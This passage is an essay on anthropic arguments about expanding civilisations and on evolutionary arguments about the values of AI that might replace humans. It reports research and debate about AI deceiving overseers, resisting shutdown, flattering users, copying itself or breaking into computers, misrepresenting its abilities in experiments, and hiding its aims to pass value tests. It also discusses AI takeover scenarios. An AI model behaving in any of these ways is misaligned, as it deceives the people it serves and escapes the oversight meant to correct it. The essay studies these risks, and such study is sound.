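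Commenters on the post suggested two ways around this problem. An AI might want nothing beyond its solar system, for instance if it cared only about stimulating its own reward signal. Or it might spread at almost the speed of light, so that we would see it only shortly before it arrived. At 99.9% of light speed, an AI crossing the 100,000 light years of our galaxy would arrive 100 years after its light. Another commenter replied that if such expansion were common, most civilisations that saw an empty sky would have appeared much earlier than we did, before the AIs took over the available planets.

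SIA turns the visibility objection into an argument against expanding AI. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, let $\gamma$ be the rate at which civilisations reach our stage in unoccupied space, $q$ the fraction that go on to spread between galaxies, and $v$ their speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The number that find themselves in unoccupied space today is proportional to

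$$\gamma\,e^{-\gamma q v^3 s},$$

where $s$ depends on the history of the universe. The exponential is the fraction of space that nobody has yet taken over. With a log-uniform prior for $\gamma$, averaging over its possible values gives

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\gamma\,e^{-\gamma q v^3 s}\,d\gamma = \frac{1}{q v^3 s}.$$

SIA therefore divides the prior for $q$ by $q$. Someone who thought values of 0.5 and 0.001 were equally likely should become 99.8% sure of 0.001. The huge populations that expanding civilisations might later support don't affect this, because none of those observers is in our position.

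The fraction $q$ includes both machines that replaced their makers and civilisations that spread under their own control. Suppose we start with three equally likely views of what civilisations at our stage normally do: nearly all produce an AI that replaces them and spreads, nearly all spread under their own control, or only one in a million spreads at all. Under Olson and Ord's formula, the last view becomes about a million times as probable as either of the others. The first two remain equally likely, so the formula lowers the probability of a future in space for both people and machines. It gives no reason to think that an AI able to spread would be safe. SIA also makes it more likely that an AI kills its makers and then does not spread, because that outcome would fit the last view.

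Olson and Ord show that the shift applies separately to every independent obstacle that all civilisations face. If the chance of spreading is the chance of surviving long enough multiplied by the chance that survivors choose to spread, SIA lowers our estimates of both. So we can't attribute the whole reduction to harmless causes, such as civilisations preferring to stay at home. Even a perfect search of the sky that found nobody would not change the estimate of $q$.

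Their formula also divides the prior for speed by $v^3$, which multiplies the odds of a top speed of 10% of light speed, rather than 90%, by 729. Such a search would reverse that shift. They suggest that, without such a search, progress towards very fast spacecraft would be evidence against this use of SIA, and so against the pessimistic conclusion about survival that it leads to.

### A universe of expanding civilisations

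Hanson and colleagues use a similar model to explain why humans appeared so early. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some lasting two thousand times as long, and life is much more likely to complete the hard steps on planets with more time. They calculate that over 99% of advanced life should appear after today unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

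Their explanation is that expanding civilisations, which they call "grabby", will soon fill the universe. Anyone who is going to evolve under an empty sky has to do so before then. In their model, the chance that an expander would arise in a region about the size of a galaxy by time $t$ after the Big Bang is

$$\left(\frac{t}{k}\right)^n,$$

unless another has already taken the region. Here $k$ is a timescale (not a birth rank), and $n$ comes from the number of hard steps. The speed of expansion is the third parameter.

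| Parameter | Evidence for it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power, $n$ | Hard steps in Earth's history | 6, with a plausible range of 3 to 12 |
| Timescale, $k$ | Today's date, taken as typical of when expanders arise | Known to within a factor of about two |
| Speed | No visible alien regions in our sky | More than half the speed of light |

The speed estimate relies on a selection effect. Slow expanders would create large altered regions that others could see in the sky. If expanders are fast, they could already have arrived from most places close enough for their light to have reached us, and then we would not be here.

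With these estimates, expanders already control 40 to 50% of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. A higher $n$ makes expanders appear closer together in time and space, so each gets fewer galaxies and meets its neighbours sooner. The value of $n$ for regions of space can be higher than the number of hard steps on Earth, for instance if civilisations must pass more hard steps before they can spread. But if the recent estimates of about two steps on Earth are right, and planets of long-lived stars are poor places for life, it is less surprising that humans appeared so early, and this explanation is less necessary.

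The model makes the strong assumptions that some civilisations produce expanders within about ten million years of reaching our stage, and that all expanders spread at the same steady speed, visibly change the regions they take, and never die out unless another expander displaces them. It doesn't specify whether expanders are biological or mechanical. Hanson and colleagues argue that the motives of most civilisations hardly matter, because the few that do expand will take up most of the space. The model therefore can't predict whether our own successors will expand, and Hanson and colleagues leave open the chance that they will.

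"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that there must be more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for each one that expands before we should expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy. For us to expect one to be active there now, the ratio must exceed ten million to one, even if each lasts a million years. If the model is right, finding a quiet civilisation in our galaxy would suggest that very few civilisations ever expand, which would be bad news for anyone who hopes that humanity will spread.

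Cook reran the analysis with a wider range of assumptions and found that the result depends on whether one uses SIA or SSA. Under SIA, it is almost certain that many expanders will arise within the region that light from Earth could ever reach. This can hold even if each civilisation is unlikely to expand, because SIA favours worlds with so many civilisations. In one possible world that fits the evidence well, 2.5% of civilisations expand, which gives about 7,000 expanders in a volume the size of the observable universe. Under SSA, with all observers in advanced civilisations as the reference class, Cook is about 85% confident that no expanders will arise within reach. The SSA result reverses if it is certain that planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life, because our early date then needs another explanation.

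### Machines that spread quietly

All of this assumes that we would notice an expanding civilisation. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) argues that we might not. Once AI can run and extend industry away from a home planet, it could send small probes to other stars as backups, archives and observatories. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of light speed has about as much kinetic energy as a square kilometre of solar collectors in space would supply in a few hours. Such probes could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years. To avoid unnecessary risk, they might hibernate, limit their own copying and leave living planets alone.

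Sergey Popov has argued that rational AI would reject galactic expansion if the main motives for it were prestige or romance. Ivliev replies that a backup is worth sending whenever

$$pV > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance of a disaster that would destroy a civilisation confined to one place, $V$ is the value it puts on its survival, and $c$ is the cost of the backup in the same units. Since $c$ would be tiny, some civilisations would send probes even if most did not. Ivliev infers from the lack of any known probes that no old civilisation within reach of us ever achieved this level of industry. For now the inference is weak, because hardly anyone has searched the Moon or the asteroids for small, inactive machines.

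If machines expanded quietly, AI could more easily have replaced its makers across the galaxy without our noticing. Quiet expansion would also avoid most of the SIA penalty, because probes that leave living planets alone don't prevent civilisations like ours from arising. But all or nearly all of the machines would have to be quiet. Ivliev doubts that every civilisation would choose to stay at home, and there is as much reason to doubt that every one that left would expand quietly.

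### Conclusions that survive a change of rule

In the table, "later minds" are the people or conscious machines that might follow us.

| Conclusion | SSA or FIC, class of people at our stage | SSA or FIC, class that includes later minds | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity will have few descendants, judging by birth rank | No change | More likely | No change |
| Conscious machines will not dominate the future, judging by our being human | No change | More likely | No change |
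| The filter is ahead of us | Little change | More likely | Much more likely, unless civilisations simulate people like us |
| Few civilisations near us have spread visibly at moderate speeds | More likely | More likely | More likely |

Only the last conclusion holds in every column, because it comes from observing the sky. It puts no limit on how often AI replaces its makers. If ours is the only civilisation in the observable universe, we would see an empty sky even if every civilisation at our stage later produced an AI that replaced it and spread.

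## What evolution can tell us about the values of successors

If machines do replace people, their values will matter a great deal. Earth's history includes many cases of one species displacing another, but natural selection had shaped both species in every case. There is no completed case of a designed intelligence replacing its designers.

Evolution offers precedents for merger as well as displacement. Complex cells arose when one microbe took in another, and *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a proposal by Paul Rainey and his colleague Hochberg that humans and AI could one day merge into a single "evolutionary individual" in much the same way. Most writers on AI have drawn other lessons from evolution: that a trained AI won't have the goals its developers trained it for, that competition will make AI selfish, or that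 intelligence leads to good values.

### Contraception and the aims of training

Natural selection favoured our ancestors according to their inclusive genetic fitness, which is how many copies of their genes they left, including copies carried by relatives. Hardly anyone tries to maximise this, and many people use contraception. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue from such cases that developers can't count on an AI wanting what they trained it for. Hanson paraphrases them in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* as saying that it would have been very hard to predict from natural selection that people would like ice cream or sucralose, and that it would be just as hard to predict what an AI will want once it is powerful enough to kill us.

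The book's online supplement explains why training might produce even stranger results than evolution did. According to *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, the human genome holds about 750 megabytes and has to specify a whole brain, so natural selection strongly favours simple solutions. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and the simplest way to make an animal look like a good friend was to make it one. Developers train AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which hold roughly a thousand times as much data as the genome. A model that size has room to learn what friends say in millions of situations without caring about anyone, just as, Yudkowsky and Soares point out, a person can predict what drunk people will say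 without getting drunk.

Critics of the analogy reply that evolution never acted on human values directly. It shaped the brain's rewards and its way of learning, and each person's values then formed through experience. Training changes a model's parameters much as experience changes a brain, so learning within a lifetime is the closer comparison. It is also easier to study, because there are billions of people to observe, while our species evolved only once. People usually value things similar to those they have found rewarding, so someone who grew up loving a dog is unlikely to want a world without dogs. But they don't simply pursue their brain's reward signal. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure if it also killed a member of their family.

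The critics also have an explanation for why evolution failed to make people care about fitness. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an early essay on the subject, notes that nobody had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago. Selection can't favour individuals who care about an idea that nobody has. Language models do have concepts for what their developers want, though a model can understand an aim without adopting it.

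The comparison with human learning also has a gap, because an AI doesn't inherit human rewards and its developers have to choose what to reward. Similarly, a snake with human-level intelligence, raised by a human family, would probably not acquire human values, because its brain would find different things rewarding. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* therefore compares training to dog breeding. Over about ten thousand years, dogs evolved smaller adrenal glands than wolves and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. The essay acknowledges that such breeding might not make a much more powerful animal safe, since superintelligent dogs might replace us with owners who played with them more. Developers can also reward the wrong thing, such as flattery that keeps users coming back.

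Contraception shows that a process can select very hard for one result and produce a mind that wants something else, but not how often this happens. Someone who starts out treating every frequency from never to always as equally likely should put the chance of it happening in the next such process at 50% before seeing the human case and 67% after. The selection effect probably doesn't bias this estimate much, since a species that cared about its genes above all else could presumably have produced observers too. But applying the 67% to AI assumes that AI training is the same kind of process as natural selection, and the critics have good reasons to doubt that.

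### Who does the selecting

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes a different argument that doesn't depend on how training works. Natural selection occurs in any medium where individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions because developers build many versions, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

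Hendrycks then argues that competition determines which versions spread. One company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a rival might tell its own not to get caught. The rival's AI has more options, so it will sometimes do better and never has to do worse. Competitors copy it, and people who insist on checking every decision fall behind. Over many generations, this favours AI that deceives, gathers power and makes itself hard to switch off. Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish whether or not the AI intends anything by it. On this argument, it isn't enough for some developers to build unselfish systems, because selfish ones would outcompete them.

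In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich answer that dogs meet the same three conditions, yet breeders have made them meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. They say the argument they are answering defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, but its conclusion holds only for blind selection in the wild. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and so far people decide which AI systems to copy. They don't think domestication guarantees safety, since an army could breed AI for killing. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision, would be a grave danger.

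If people keep control, AI may be more likely to become servile than selfish. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and sycophantic. Hendrycks also expects flattery, because an AI can spread by only appearing useful. Both accounts therefore predict that today's chatbots will flatter users, so seeing them do it doesn't favor either account. The accounts differ over what happens when an AI could do better by escaping its users' control than by pleasing them.

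Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, doubt that breeders can control the outcome even while they control the copying. Breeders of complex AI have to judge it by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophes. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, for example, 100,000 tests have a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong, but a billion uses would cause about a thousand disasters. *Reply to Boudry* also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), written for Quillette, Boudry argues that we are further from uncontrolled evolution than they suggest. The experiments show that AI can copy itself, which makes escape possible, but uncontrolled evolution would involve populations of escaped AI competing over many generations,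 which the experiments don't show.

Researchers have begun to test selection on a small scale. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 AI agents that earned 100 units for each answer to an arithmetic problem. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, it was replaced by a new one that had an altered copy of a successful agent's instructions. In one market, agents were fined 500 units for each wrong answer, so they had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, they paid one unit for each token (a word or fragment of a word) they wrote, and there was no fine for wrong answers.

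| Market | Correct answers, round 1 | Correct answers, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The agents never learned the rules or their results, so they could not have been scheming. The outcome supports Boudry and Friederich's point that whoever sets the terms determines what evolves, but it also supports the worry that people will get something they didn't ask for. In the second market, agents earned the same for right and wrong answers, so the rules did not directly favour mistakes. Accuracy still collapsed, because it depends on working through a problem at length, and the market penalised length. Honesty could decline similarly if it interfered with something customers paid for, and it would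 be much harder to measure than arithmetic.

### Whether selection could favour helping people

Natural selection has also produced cooperation. Vampire bats share blood with members of their group that have failed to feed, and worker ants never breed at all. Hendrycks accepts this but doubts that the usual causes would lead AI to help humans. Returning favours pays only while the other side has something to offer, which people may not have for long. Selection for helping relatives works when

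$$r\,b > c,$$

where $r$ is the relatedness of the helper to the one it helps, $b$ the benefit and $c$ the cost. Humans and AI have no such relatedness. Competition between groups would favour human members only if they made a group of AIs more effective. All of these causes could make AIs cooperate with one another and leave people out.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) describes a way around this. In its model, helping people slows an AI lineage's immediate growth but protects it against risks that threaten the whole population. Suppose, for example, that self-directed copies of an AI triple in a good year and fall to a fifth of their number in a bad one, while the number of helpful copies stays constant. After one year of each, self-directed copies are down to $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$ of their original number, and helpful ones are still at 1. A lineage that begins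 each year with half its copies of each type doubles in the good year and shrinks to 0.6 of its size in the bad one, which leaves it at 1.2 times its original size. Selection therefore favours the mixture over either type alone.

For this to work, the AI has to depend on people, but it doesn't have to care about anyone. The benefits must also be targeted accurately, because below a minimum accuracy, selection in the model favours no helpfulness, even if the AI lineages can't restore themselves after a failure.

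Control could also pass from people to the AI systems. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) expects that humans will at first decide which systems get computing power, but that the traits of later systems will increasingly depend on how well earlier ones design and spread their descendants. Boudry and Friederich note that an intelligent AI would select its successors with foresight rather than blindly. This answers the argument from natural selection, but it gives humans little reason for reassurance, because the AI would use that foresight to serve whatever aims it already had.

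### Progress and worthy successors

Some people would welcome succession. Hendrycks quotes the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who accepts that humans won't remain "the crown of creation" because they are part of a grander movement towards complexity. Another AI scientist, Richard Sutton, expects superhuman AI to be "beyond humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad". The futurist John Smart describes such a movement more specifically in *John Smart*, an episode of the podcast The Trajectory, where he says that intelligence passes through constrained stages, from chemistry to biology to nervous systems to digital minds. The host, Daniel Faggella, asks which intelligences would be a "worthy successor" to humanity, a cautious question because it allows for unworthy successors.

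Even if Smart is right about the stages, we could use them only to predict what comes next, not to judge whether it would be good. Natural selection has left people with a taste for too much sugar, and it has led male lions to kill cubs that other males fathered. Hendrycks adds that unrestrained evolution could be bad for the AIs too, if it trapped them in endless arms races.

The best argument for optimism relies on reason instead of evolution. People have gradually extended moral concern from their own tribe to other nations and races, and if they did so by discovering moral truths, a better reasoner might discover more. Hendrycks replies that this makes humans safe only if three things are true: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans when AI applies them, and AI acts on them. Someone who was 80% sure of each, and treated them as independent, should be only 51%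 sure of all three. The second is open to doubt, because an AI that set out to maximise the total pleasure in the world might conclude that digital minds would use the space and energy better than humans do.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that kindness came about largely by accident. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, also from their book's supplement, they suggest that our ancestors predicted what other apes would do by using their own brains as a model, and that sympathy was a side effect. Someone who sees a rock land on another person's toe winces partly because the two brains are so alike. An AI doesn't have a humanlike body or start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about people in some other way. They add that culture was fragile too, since the movement to end slavery owed a good deal to the Christian belief that God made everyone. They admit that their account of sympathy is a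 guess, but it is enough to show that a species could become kind even if minds don't generally tend to.

### Values that observers were bound to find

Humans are the only species known to have built AI, and one species can't show whether intelligent species converge on the same values. Suppose there are 100 possible sets of basic values. On one hypothesis, all intelligent species end up with the same set, but nobody can predict which. On the other, each species gets a set at random. Either way, the probability that humans would have the values they do is 1 in 100, so our values aren't evidence for either hypothesis. If we found that an independently evolved species shared our values, the odds of convergence relative to chance would increase by a factor of 100. Finding shared values across human cultures wouldn't provide the same evidence, because those cultures share a brain design and much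 of their past.

We ask about kindness because we already value it, so finding it in ourselves is not evidence in the way that bats' sonar is. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders. If observers could exist without such kindness, our having it would seem to favor a figure of 50% over one of 1% by a factor of fifty. But a species that prized loyalty to the hive would find that its own ancestors had evolved that loyalty, and could make the same calculation. In the comments on *What is human morals and metamorals?*, Hanson asks Yudkowsky whether the universe was terribly lucky to have produced humanlike values. Yudkowsky replies that it looks like a "moral miracle" only because we are judging evolution's path by the values it gave us.

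The usual selection effect applies to language, culture and cooperation. Building AI takes recorded knowledge and thousands of people who can work together, most of them unrelated. If only one intelligent species in a thousand could cooperate on that scale, every species that built AI would still have that ability. The fact that humans have these abilities is therefore very little evidence of how common they are among minds in general.

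Evolution may tell us something about the values of other species that build AI, since they probably had to cooperate to build it. But their cooperation need not have depended on our kind of sympathy. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the old science fiction idea that aliens as closely related as ants in a nest could cooperate without any fellow feeling for outsiders. The argument also doesn't extend to the AI itself, which didn't have to cooperate in order to exist. If it cooperates, it may be because it learned from a cooperative species' writing, or because its developers rewarded it for doing so.

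Evolutionary debunking arguments also pose a problem for anyone who wants to give AI the right values. According to these arguments, natural selection shaped our moral beliefs for reasons that had nothing to do with whether those beliefs are true. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad propose a "parliamentary approach", which would give several moral views some influence.

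### Evidence from AI systems

Experiments on AI systems are more direct evidence than any of these analogies, and researchers can repeat them. Pilgrim and colleagues ran 30 populations, whereas human values evolved once. They also review an earlier study by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents played a game of giving over ten generations and the more successful half survived each generation. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o and did not reliably rise among those built on Gemini 1.5. The rules of selection were the same for all three, so a general rule that selection makes AI selfish, or that intelligence makes it kind, would not have predicted the results. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that the models tended to rewrite strategies in a particular direction regardless of which strategies succeeded, so Pilgrim and colleagues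 included populations without selection.

Other recent experiments give the pessimists some support. In a 2026 study by Ying and colleagues, agents that rewrote their own instructions while bidding for contracts came to misrepresent their abilities, and won more contracts by doing so. El and Zou found in 2025 that training models to win an audience's approval also increased harmful behaviour. Both results concern particular models under particular pressures so, unlike the argument from contraception, they give developers specific behaviour to measure in their own systems and try to remove.

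Such tests can't show how an AI would behave once it no longer depended on people, the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most. Boudry and Friederich accept that an AI which understood how people were selecting it might hide its aims. A very capable AI might therefore pass every test of its values whether or not it shared ours, in which case good results would be weak evidence that it did. Researchers would then have to look for the difference inside the model, which is far easier to do with an AI than with an extinct ancestor.
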